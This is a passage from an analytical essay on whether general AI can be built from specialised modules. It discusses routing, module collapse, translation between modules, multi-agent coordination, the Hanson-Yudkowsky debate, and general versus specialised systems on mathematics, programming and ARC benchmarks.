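Liao and colleagues also argue that there is an ideal number of specialists, because adding more reduces the specialists' errors but increases the router's. This is plausible, but they have not derived it. Their formula gives the specialists' error as KC/N^(1/d), where K is the number of specialists and C is a constant, so if d stays fixed, the error rises in proportion to K. It could fall only if dividing the work more finely also reduced d, and the formula does not show how d depends on K.

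Liao and colleagues then extend the argument from routers to networks of agents that pass work to one another. Suppose ten agents work in a chain, and each adds an error of the same size. The final error is about 26 times that of one agent if each agent also multiplies the error it receives by 1.2, but only about 4.5 times if each multiplies it by 0.8. They sensibly recommend placing critics, votes or checks after long chains and before important decisions.

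The theorem for these networks requires the total amplification to be finite. This is true of any finite network without loops if each agent's response to errors is finite, but the amplification could still be enormous. The claim that such networks learn faster than a single model again depends on using the data's own dimension for the agents and D for the single model.

### Tasks that overlap and tasks that are new

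The basic model assumes that tasks have no structure in common, which is the opposite of the third premise. Liao and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix. They write γ for the share of each task's structure that all tasks have in common, and estimate that the specialists need Kᵈ · ε^((1−γ)(D−d)) times as many examples as a single model, where ε is the target error. The table uses the same values as before (D = 20, d = 2, K = 10 and ε = 0.1).

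| Shared structure, γ | Examples the specialists need, relative to a single model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 100 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that specialists keep an advantage whenever γ is below 1. Under their formula, this is true only if the target error is small enough. At γ = 0.9, the specialists already need more data. At γ = 1, the formula gives a ratio of 100, but the ratio should be 1 because Liao and colleagues say the modular system becomes a single model at that point. The formula also leaves out the saving in examples that Baxter's bound describes, which separate specialists lose.

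The number of tasks is also fixed from the start, and each specialist receives its share of the training data. If another task appears, the model has no specialist for it and includes no way to create one. Liao and colleagues call for automatic ways to discover how agents should be connected, but they claim efficiency only for tasks that somebody has already separated.

They also assume plentiful data and explicitly set aside learning a new task from a few examples. In an unfamiliar domain, though, a learner has few examples at first. As evidence that specialists need less data, Liao and colleagues cite LoRA, a method for adapting a large language model by training a small number of additional weights. But a specialist made this way starts with everything the large model has already learned.

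## The problem of integrating modules

Suppose engineers want a set of modules to decide whether an old bridge can carry heavier lorries. One module reads drawings, another estimates corrosion from photographs, a third calculates stresses and a fourth stores the traffic regulations. Even if every module is excellent, the system has four more jobs to do. It has to select the modules relevant to the question. It has to translate between them, since the first module marks regions of an image while the third needs thicknesses in millimetres. It has to combine their results, and averaging is not enough because corrosion changes the stress calculation. And if the system approves 40 tonnes but an inspector finds that the limit is 25, it has to work out which part caused the error.

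Software engineers do all of this by hand for problems they know about, but a general intelligence would have to do it for problems nobody planned for. The fifth premise is that this requires something general.

### Selecting a module

Jerry Fodor made the best-known argument about selection in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), which argues against massive modularity. In a mind with two modules, one for social exchanges and one for physical objects, something has to decide which inputs go to which module. If one mechanism decides, it must accept both kinds of input, so it is less specialised than either module. If each module has its own mechanism for selecting inputs, something has to decide what reaches those mechanisms, and the same problem arises one step earlier. Fodor concluded that a mind can't consist entirely of equally specialised modules.

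The argument is most persuasive when the right category is hard to recognise. Cosmides and Tooby proposed a module for detecting cheats that would work only on social exchanges. But recognising that one person owes another a favour takes knowledge of promises, prices and friendships, and may be harder than noticing afterwards that the favour was never returned.

Clark Barrett (2005) replied in *Enzymatic Computation and Cognitive Modularity* that a modular mind may not need a router. A cell contains many enzymes and other molecules mixed together, and each enzyme acts only on the molecules that fit it. Modules could similarly share one pool of information, and each could process whatever matched its template. This stops the regress, because nothing assigns the inputs. But the pool has to contain the relevant feature in a form that a template can match, so some other module must already have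 recognised the social exchange and labelled it.

Fodor's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a mechanism can accept many kinds of input while using very little information about them. A computer's operating system accepts every kind of file and often chooses a program by the last few letters of the file's name. It doesn't have to recognise pictures or music, because whoever named the file has already done so. No one has identified in advance what kind of problem an unfamiliar puzzle game such as BP35 presents.

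#### Routers that learn

Engineers can instead train a router together with its modules. According to *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019), the router at first has no good modules to choose between, and the modules can't specialise because the router sends them random mixtures of examples. A module that happens to be slightly better may then receive more examples, improve faster and receive still more. This often leads to module collapse, which *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) defines as selecting only a few of the available modules, or just one.

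Collapse is hard to reverse once it has begun. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse routers that use softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities. If there are two experts and the router gives one of them a probability of x, their equations imply that x changes at the rate

dx/dt = 2ax²(1 − x)²,

where a is that expert's advantage over the other. At x = 0.5 the rate is 0.125a, but at x = 0.01 it is only about 0.0002a. A neglected expert has little effect on the error, so training barely changes its score, and a change in its score barely changes its probability. If the advantage stays constant, an expert that starts at 1 in 10,000 takes about 100 times as long to recover as one that starts at 1 in 100. Xu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model whose experts keep learning, every expert's probability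 eventually settles above zero. Collapse can therefore last a long time without being permanent.

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) ran a controlled test of whether modules specialise, training about 20,000 networks on artificial problems that each had between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest kind of problem, a network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that identifies the rule, and has to produce α_c x₁ + β_c x₂, where each rule has its own α and β. The modular networks had as many modules as there were rules, so ideally each module would handle one rule.

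| Design | What decides how much each module contributes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | Nothing, as it has no modules | Sometimes the best when there were few rules |
| Ordinary modular network | Each module's confidence, based on the numbers and the label | Usually slightly better than the single network |
| Label-only modular network | A router that sees only the label | Less collapse, but still imperfect specialisation |
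| Assigned modular network | The researchers, who give each rule its own module | Best in most comparisons, especially with many rules |

The label-only network is the most informative case because the label identifies the rule, so the router only needed to assign each label its own module. It still often failed to do this. Both collapse and poor specialisation worsened as the number of rules increased, which is a bad sign for a system that needs thousands of modules.

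These networks were small, and Mittal and colleagues did not tune their training settings or add a penalty for uneven use of the modules. Developers of large mixture-of-experts models normally include such a penalty. *Modular Deep Learning* lists other remedies, such as rewarding a varied choice of modules or training the router at a different speed from the modules. So the experiment shows that specialisation doesn't happen reliably by itself, but engineers might still be able to produce it.

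But preventing collapse does not always help. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) examines an emotion-recognition network with seven experts and fewer than 4,000 training examples. The router relied on so few experts that the network effectively had 1.88. Passing information between the different kinds of input before they reached the experts made the router's choices much more varied, and it began to send different emotions to different experts, but accuracy did not improve. Varied routing can also be weak evidence of specialisation in larger models, because an expert's selection need not reflect knowledge of a subject, as *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues.

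#### Routers for finished models

Choosing among models that already work avoids the chicken-and-egg problem, and many companies now sell or use routers that pick a language model for each question. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) found that different models were best in different domains. A model's label was not always a good guide, since one trained for finance was among the best at programming. The most successful routers were up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, or matched it at 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers failed to beat the best single model.

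Routers do much worse on questions that only a few models can answer. Li and colleagues tested 20 small models and looked at the questions that at most three of them got right. On these questions, two of the leading routers picked a successful model about 24% of the time. This was a modest improvement on random choice, which would have succeeded at most 15% of the time.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five collections of questions. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. The best versions were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an ideal router that always picks a model with the right answer when one exists. One of the simplest methods, which finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them, was about as good as any.

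Lu and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general, not which will get a particular question right. Ten times more training data, larger networks for processing the questions and further fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 points. The routers had to choose a model without access to any model's attempt at an answer. A router may need to understand much of the geometry in a hard problem to predict which of nine models will solve it.

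When the tasks are familiar, a fixed table can handle most of the selection between modules. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports a test of 14 models on 294 questions of seven types, in three languages. The best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69. A table that assigned a model to each type of task in advance answered 262 correctly for $3.33. This supports the view that selection can be simple, but somebody had to list the seven types and know the type of each question.

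Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. None did better than choosing at random between two good models in proportions that matched the router's total cost, and some did more than 10 percentage points worse.

One reason is that developers usually judge routers by how many correct answers they get for the money. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + e^(d−θ)), where d is the question's difficulty and θ is the model's ability. On a question of difficulty 1, a strong model with θ = 2 has a 73% chance and a weak model with θ = 0 has a 27% chance. At difficulty 5, their chances are 4.7% and 0.7%. Paying for the strong model adds 46 percentage points on the easier question but only four on the harder one, so a router with a limited budget has little reason to send the hardest questions to the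 strongest model.

Another reason is that the models had too little specialised ability for a router to exploit. Wang and colleagues at the AI company Fastino Labs built a router that does respond to difficulty, but it was no more accurate than random choice at the same cost. *RouterWorld* (2026) describes routers that settled on always using the strongest model, and calls this rational because that model was also the most cost-efficient in its tests. However, according to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), Lai and Ye found that routers chose the most expensive model even when cheaper ones were good enough.

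Most of these routers choose between general models with overlapping abilities. Chess engines and protein-folding programs would be much easier to tell apart, so the poor results are only weak evidence that routing between narrow modules would fail. But a wrong choice between narrow modules would be worse, because a chess engine cannot predict how a protein folds, even poorly.

### Translating between modules

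Each module represents information in its own way. If every pair of modules needs a translator in each direction, m modules need m(m − 1) translators. If the modules communicate through a common format, each needs only one translator into that format and one out of it, for a total of 2m.

| Modules | A translator for each direction of each pair | A common format |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
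| 1,000 | 999,000 | 2,000 |

A common format also makes it easier to add modules. An eleventh module needs 20 new translators if every pair of modules translates directly, but only two if all modules share a format. The format has to be able to express whatever one module might need from another, including modules that don't exist yet. Copying a table from a spreadsheet into a letter, for example, usually preserves the numbers but loses the formulas, so if someone later changes one number, the others that depend on it won't update.

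#### A shared workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes how the brain might share information without a router. It is a theory of consciousness, but it can also serve as a design for integrating modules. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* explains that the brain's modules mostly work independently but compete about ten times a second to share information. The module whose information has the highest confidence wins and puts that information into a small common memory. Every other module can read this memory and check whether the contents are useful. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) compares the workspace to a clipboard through which any two programs can share information.

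The design works well only if one module's confidence means the same as another's. Suppose the corrosion module always reports 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time, while the drawing module reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the design always follows the corrosion module, though the drawing module is more reliable. In 2021 the mathematicians Manuel and Lenore Blum added a mechanism to stop modules from overstating their confidence. Any such correction requires some way to find out later which modules were right and which were responsible for errors.

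A workspace also doesn't translate information between modules by itself. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux suggest that the neurons connected to each module learn to convert the shared information into that module's local code. Dehaene concedes that the details are vague and hopes that engineers will supply them.

In 2021, Ryota Kanai and Rufin VanRullen proposed one way to integrate modules. A language model places each word at a point in a space, with related words close together. Suppose two models use flat maps. The English one puts "love" at (1, 0) and "stone" at (0, 2), and the French one puts "amour" at (0, 1) and "pierre" at (−2, 0). If we rotate the English map 90 degrees anticlockwise, both pairs of words line up, which gives us a dictionary without anyone having to write it. Real maps have hundreds of dimensions and many thousands of words. Kanai and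 VanRullen argue that the same method could join a vision module to a language module, even if engineers had trained them separately.

Alignment is possible only when the two maps have nearly the same shape. English and French have similar maps because their speakers talk about the same world. The maps in vision and language models also match on broad categories, but less well on finer distinctions. Nobody has shown that maps of chess positions and of proteins have a common shape, and if they don't, no rotation will turn one into the other. Translation by alignment therefore depends on the third premise, that domains share regularities.

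The small size of the workspace may also encourage modules to find such regularities. Yoshua Bengio argues that a narrow channel helps because it forces a system to look for the simple rules behind what it perceives. If modules can send only a few variables at a time, the most valuable messages will be short descriptions that many modules can use. A modular system with a workspace might then develop the kind of shared patterns that modules were supposed to make unnecessary. This prediction is plausible, but engineers have not yet tested it on modules from very different domains.

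Kanai and two colleagues found several features of a workspace in Perceiver, a 2021 Google DeepMind model that combines text, images and sound. It had fairly independent modules, a way to select among them and a working memory, although nobody had designed it as a workspace. But Perceiver learned its common format by training on several kinds of data in one network, so it is not an example of joining existing modules.

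#### Language as the common format

People might use language as their common format. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) tested this idea in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*. They hid an object in one corner of a small rectangular room with one blue wall, then had people turn around with their eyes closed until they were disoriented. The shape of the room narrows the search to two opposite corners, because both have, say, a long wall on the left, so people need the blue wall to tell them apart.

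Adults normally use both clues. When they had to repeat recorded speech during the task, they searched the two corners about equally often, as if they had forgotten the blue wall. When they had to clap back a rhythm instead, they still mostly chose the correct corner. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that people need language, such as the phrase "left of the blue wall", to combine information from separate systems for shape and colour.

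Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) challenged this conclusion in *Is Language Necessary for Human Spatial Reorientation?* They reproduced the effect of repeating speech when people did not know what the task would be, but not when people received clear instructions. A spatial task without words interfered at least as much as repeating speech, and neither task stopped people from using the coloured feature in a larger room. Other studies have found that fish and monkeys can combine the shape of a space with a coloured landmark. Language may help people combine such information, but it evidently isn't necessary for doing so.

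Using natural language to link modules has clearer advantages for machines. AI agents built on language models can already read and write English, so engineers can connect them without designing a new format. But a chess engine or a protein-folding program can't read English, and the usual way to add this ability is to attach a language model. Each module then has a broadly trained interface, and much of the system's general competence may be in these interfaces.

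Language also leaves out much of what a model has computed. Imas, Koh and Legg point out in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) that copies of one model represent information internally in the same way, so they could pass on their complete working state without translation. This favours teams of identical general models over teams of different specialists.

### Combining partial results

A mixture of experts combines results by multiplying each chosen expert's output by a weight from the router and adding them up. This works because the experts usually train together, so they learn to use the same internal representation.

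In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) combine separately trained experts so that organisations can contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation starts with the same public language model and trains a new expert on its own data, alongside a frozen copy of the public model. Because the frozen copies are identical, the experts all learn to work with the same public model, even though they never train together. Each organisation also trains a small piece of the router to recognise its kind of data. The developers then put all the experts and router pieces into one model.

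Across 31 tests, the combined model scored 41% higher on average, in relative terms, than the public model alone. It also did about 10% better than earlier methods of merging models. An organisation can later withdraw its expert without anyone retraining the others. This is good evidence that modules trained separately can work together. However, all the experts began as copies of one general model and kept its internal code, so the translation problem hardly arose. Joining networks with nothing in common would be a much harder test.

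Teams of AI agents combine results by exchanging messages. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents that had the same tools and token budget. Teams did better mainly on tasks that their members could work on in parallel. On financial analysis, where one agent can examine revenue while another examines costs, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On web search, teams whose members communicated directly did about 9% better. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

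Planning suffers because information can be lost when agents hand over work. If a plan has ten steps with a different agent for each, the work changes hands nine times. If each handover preserves everything the next agent needs 95% of the time, all nine do so only 63% of the time. A single agent has everything in one place and doesn't use tokens on messages. Agents in a team also need to check each other's work. In Kim and colleagues' study, agents that worked without any checks amplified errors about 17 times, compared with about four times with a central coordinator.

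Imas and colleagues cite these results as evidence that coordinating is a separate ability from doing individual tasks well. They add that using extra agents has improved performance only about half as much as letting one agent reason for longer. OpenAI's researchers have found that agents trained as a team tend to end up working independently instead of dividing the work.

These teams all used general language models. Any member of the financial team could have attempted the entire analysis, so the comparison measures the benefits and costs of dividing work that one model could do alone. Narrow modules would gain more from being joined, because none of them could do the whole task, but they would also have more trouble interpreting each other's outputs. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether narrow modules can be joined, as are most examples of patchwork AGI.

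### Assigning blame

Within a single network, gradient descent already adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. But the calculation behind this, called backpropagation, needs every step to respond smoothly to small changes. According to Scientific American, it fails at an abrupt choice, such as using one module and ignoring the rest. A network can avoid the problem by blending options, for example 80% of one and 20% of another, but then it must run both. In 2021, Bengio and colleagues developed another approach in which a network makes definite choices and trains in both directions, from input to output and back.

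Modules from different companies usually can't use either method. Even when modules train together, a score for the final answer may not show which module was responsible for it. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* notes that, at the start of training, a router cannot determine which of the modules it selected caused an improvement.

One way to find the module that caused a failure is to repeat the task with each module replaced in turn. With ten modules, this takes ten tests. If the failure depends on a pair of modules, there are 45 pairs to test, and if it could involve any number of modules, there are 1,023 combinations. Each test also needs a quick and reliable measure of success. Engineers can rerun a bridge calculation a thousand times, but they may have to wait years to learn whether the answer was right.

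Sometimes every module works correctly but the connection between them is faulty. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-seconds, while another read the same figures as newton-seconds. The second program therefore underestimated the effect by a factor of about 4.45. Testing either program's arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because finding it required knowing which unit each program used.

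Something similar happens in teams of language models. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined records of agents' conversations and identified 14 kinds of failure. In some cases, an agent withheld information that another needed or ignored what another had said. In others, the team stopped too early or did not check its answer. According to Imas and colleagues, these systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. We cannot tell from that range how much of the failure was due to coordination, because a single model might also have failed on many of the tasks. Identifying the failures also required readers who could follow the whole conversation and understand what each agent should have done.

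### Whether the integrator would be the general intelligence

These difficulties suggest an argument against the modular approach. An integrator must know what a new problem requires in order to select modules for it. It must also know what the modules' results mean in order to translate and combine them, and what each module should have done in order to identify which one caused an error. An integrator that could do all this in every domain would understand every domain, so it would already be the general intelligence and the modules would only be its tools.

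The argument goes too far in equating integration with competence. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that language models already contain a rich store of patterns and mainly lack a layer that recruits the right ones, checks the reasoning, remembers earlier commitments and decides when to stop. Chang considers the store just as necessary, since the coordinating layer would otherwise have nothing to work with. An integrator can therefore be very broad without being very capable on its own, just as a hospital administrator may coordinate surgeons well without being able to operate.

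Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 2,021,027 by hand is tedious, but anyone who can multiply can check that 1,009 × 2,003 gives that number. When a domain has such a test, an integrator can try several modules and keep the answer that passes. But a game such as BP35 has no stated goal to check answers against.

Fixed protocols can coordinate modules with even less understanding. Internet routers use the address on each packet to forward it, whether it contains a song or a tax return. The table that assigned language models by type of task worked similarly. In both cases, people did the difficult part in advance by choosing the address format or the list of tasks. A protocol can carry content its designers never imagined, as the internet's does, but the programs at each end must still be able to use it.

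Markets adapt to changes that nobody planned for. Friedrich Hayek (1945) used the example of tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Imas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to specialists. In their model, a worker with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing has an overall competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, as does a worker with the opposite skills. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 2/(1/5 + 1/5) = 5. Competition between firms brings the two kinds of worker together, and no central planner has to understand both jobs.

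However, the model starts from this outcome. It describes the market after workers have found the firms that suit them and leaves out how they discover who is good at what.

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) shows mathematically how agents that are much simpler could divide roles. Pairs of agents repeatedly play a game in which each chooses to go or defer, like drivers who meet on a narrow road. If one goes and the other defers, the one that goes scores 6 and the other scores 2. If both defer, they score 3 each, and if both go, they lose 1 each. If each agent goes at random half of the time, neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and they average 2.5 points, compared with 4 for agents that always take opposite roles.

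Each agent has a record of its past choices, and others can see a noisy version of it. An agent tends to go when it appears from the records to go more often than its partner, and each choice then strengthens its record. If this feedback is strong enough, small random differences grow until the population divides into agents that usually go and agents that usually defer. No agent needs to understand the whole system. But the rules and scores are fixed in advance, and every encounter is scored immediately. The mathematics does not cover problems in which agents must first discover what counts as success.

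A market of narrow modules could still deal with new problems by trial and error. Modules might pay for the right to attempt a task and earn money when they succeed, so those that chose tasks badly would run out of money. Given enough attempts, the market could find useful combinations of modules in unforeseen domains without an intelligent integrator. But the market as a whole would then be a general learner by the definition used so far, because a single procedure would be acquiring competence in many domains. The regress argument is right that something in the system has to be general, but it doesn't follow that one component must understand everything.

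A more serious objection is that trial and error could take years because, as with the brain's surplus of mental tools, there are so many possible combinations of modules to search through. An integrator that recognised a new problem as partly like an old one could start with a few promising combinations, but to recognise the likeness it would need a pattern that applies to both problems.

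## General and specialised systems compared on the same tasks

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI could quickly overtake the rest of the world. The answer depended partly on what makes a system competent in many domains, and we can now compare their forecasts with what happened. General and specialised systems have also since attempted many of the same exams, puzzles and games.

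### Accumulated content or general architecture

In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson expected competence to come mainly from what he called content, a huge stock of small innovations that many people build up over a long time. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use each tool to build better ones, but his team never became radically more productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones.

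Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, meaning a general way of learning, such as knowing to look for causes. He expected a few deep insights to provide most of it. A well-designed mind would then need less data and computing power than a person does, and could acquire knowledge for itself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible, since a system that already knows a lot can learn faster. Yudkowsky thought a store of sentences was not knowledge.

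Hanson (2011) predicted in *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate that year, that the broad abilities of future AI would come mainly from content and computing power, with general architecture adding little. The research group AI Impacts summarises his view as a belief in many tools that are not fully general.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program. Earlier versions had learned from the games of human experts and used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned without hand-made features or human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, and was the strongest version up to that time.

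In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. DeepMind had thrown away centuries of human knowledge about Go, and the program had improved. It had also done without specialised components from many companies, which he thought Hanson's view implied it would need. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that people do something it does not.

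Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools. Sorting procedures and linear regression, for example, outperform people at particular tasks in a wide range of domains. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool. Programmers still solve most practical problems by combining simple tools in very complicated ways, and one success in Go could not show that a few tools would eventually be enough.

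The result is good evidence about Go, because AlphaGo Zero did the same task as its predecessor with less built-in human knowledge and a simpler design. But it still needed knowledge of Go, and its network had to learn much of what human experts knew from nearly five million games against itself. DeepMind had replaced human knowledge with computing power. That is possible when a program knows the exact rules and can score each finished game with almost no computation. Medicine does not meet those conditions, so a program cannot learn it this way.

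Hanson agreed with a reader that it would be more persuasive to see a long series of AI systems become more capable without becoming more complex. Language models have since provided some evidence of this kind.

### Whose forecasts did better

People who have revisited the debate disagree about who won, partly because few of the forecasts were precise.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Result so far |
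|---|---|---|---|
| Is a database of hand-written facts a good foundation? | No | It looks promising | Favours Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems easily share what they learn? | Probably not, as each will represent things in its own way | Yes, once their designs become more alike | Mostly favours Hanson |
| How much does computing power matter? | Less than algorithms | A great deal | Favours Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Not much | Yes | Mixed |
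| Does breadth need a few insights or many? | A few | Many | Disputed |

Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about computing power. He thought a mind about as smart as a person might run on an ordinary 2008 desktop computer, but every leading model since then has needed vastly more computing power to train. Hanson was most clearly wrong about Cyc, because language models learned far more from ordinary text than Cyc did from its database.

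The last two rows matter most. Yudkowsky later said that systems such as GPT-3 generalised with even less architectural complexity than he had expected. However, his 2008 posts forecast that a few insights would be enough, which is not quite the same as forecasting a simple design. Hanson can point out that language models train on a large fraction of everything people have written, and that developers improve them through many small changes.

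A language model has a fairly simple, general architecture and an enormous amount of content, so each side of the debate was half right. Hanson was right that a broad system would need a great deal of content. But one learning procedure acquires nearly all of that content and stores it in one network, which we would not expect if breadth required many separate tools.

### Mathematics olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that two specialised systems had together solved four of them, earning 28 points, a silver-medal score one point below the gold threshold.

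AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. A version of the Gemini language model had translated about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on these by reinforcement learning. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a hand-written program that made geometrical deductions. People translated the exam problems into formal language, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have nine hours in total. DeepMind had therefore specialised the data, the search, the language of the proofs and, in geometry, the rules of deduction.

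A year later, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limits. The olympiad's own graders marked Deep Think's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's answers.

The two years had different exams, so these results don't clearly show that general systems are better. The lowest gold-medal score was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so the first five problems of 2025 may have been easier. A better comparison is with Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic that wrote its proofs in Lean. It also solved five problems in 2025, matching the general approach on the same exam.

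The general systems were also partly specialised. DeepMind gave Deep Think a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some hints about how to approach the olympiad. The specialised AlphaProof was itself built on a language model. The main change between 2024 and 2025 was that Deep Think did not need people to translate the problems or write rules of deduction for it.

Formal proof is still useful for checking work. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The checker is a module in the strict sense because it does one job and uses no information about how the proof was found.

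### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison, testing two OpenAI systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest marked out of 600. OpenAI built the specialised one, o1-ioi, by training its general model o1 further on programming and writing a strategy for the contest by hand.

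The strategy divided each problem into its official parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. It then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups in turn. A later model, o3, received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 programs. The researchers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation.

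| System | How it chose its submissions | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-written strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-written strategy | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | Most computation | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The hand-written strategy added 57 points under contest rules, and replacing the model with o3 added another 183, even with a much cruder way to choose programs. o3 also sometimes used part of that strategy without being told to, writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

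El-Kishky and colleagues attribute o3's gains to more reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. Much of that training probably involved programming, since answers to programming problems are easy to check. The result shows that a hand-written strategy can quickly become unnecessary, but it does not show that o3 won because it had learned more general patterns.

At the 2025 IOI, OpenAI entered general reasoning models that it had not trained for the contest, and said that only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, also reached the gold-medal level on those problems. The team had it write many programs, grouped these by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn.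 A year earlier, o3 had made nearly the same steps unnecessary, but a good search strategy evidently still helps when a stronger model is not available.

Developers still train specialised systems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete process for training contest specialists, which combines selected problems, artificial examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning on executable programs, and repeated correction of answers. Its developers used the 2025 contest to choose their methods, so the 2026 contest is the fairer test. They also note that existing systems often combine changes to the training data, model size and amount of computing. In those cases, nobody can tell which change produced the improvement.

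### ARC puzzles

The older ARC benchmarks use static puzzles instead of games. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In February 2026, a system that Johan Land assembled from existing general models led on ARC-AGI-2 with 72.9%. It tried several approaches to each puzzle and chose among the answers. Days later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

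Land specialised only the search and used general models for the reasoning. Deep Think also explores several lines of reasoning at once, but Google built this into the product for all kinds of problem. The comparison is therefore between different general models that used different amounts of search.

In December 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Gemini 3 Pro by itself scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2. It scored 54% when software from the company Poetiq had it repeatedly criticise and improve its answers. Both scores used the same model, so the software accounts for the 23-point gain, at a much higher cost per puzzle.

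Familiarity with the benchmark may also have helped the general models. The foundation found that a Gemini 3 model, in its reasoning, matched numbers to colours as ARC puzzles do, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had probably seen a good deal of ARC data in training. That would have given it more experience of this kind of task than the word "general" suggests, though it doesn't mean the model had memorised the hidden test puzzles.

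#### Networks that know only ARC

Some very small networks have done surprisingly well on ARC puzzles. In *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained one with 7 million parameters on the puzzles and altered copies of them. The network revises its answer repeatedly before giving it, and it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the easiest version, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from the same year that was probably thousands of times larger, scored 37% and 5%.

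In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu (2025) started with an untrained network of only 76,000 parameters for each puzzle and adjusted it to describe that puzzle in as few bits as possible. The method solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, with each network learning only from its own puzzle. Liao and Gu had specialised the architecture to treat colours as interchangeable and to handle rotated grids in the same way. The method uses compression very directly to find a regularity, and its results show how much a suitable inductive bias can achieve without transfer from other domains.

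General models have since overtaken both networks. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026 at $0.52 per puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau's network scored 40% at $1.76 per puzzle when the foundation tested it. The network's price includes training, but Gemini's leaves out most of the cost of developing it, so the small network is still a much cheaper way to reach 40% for someone building a system from scratch.

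#### One model with two scores

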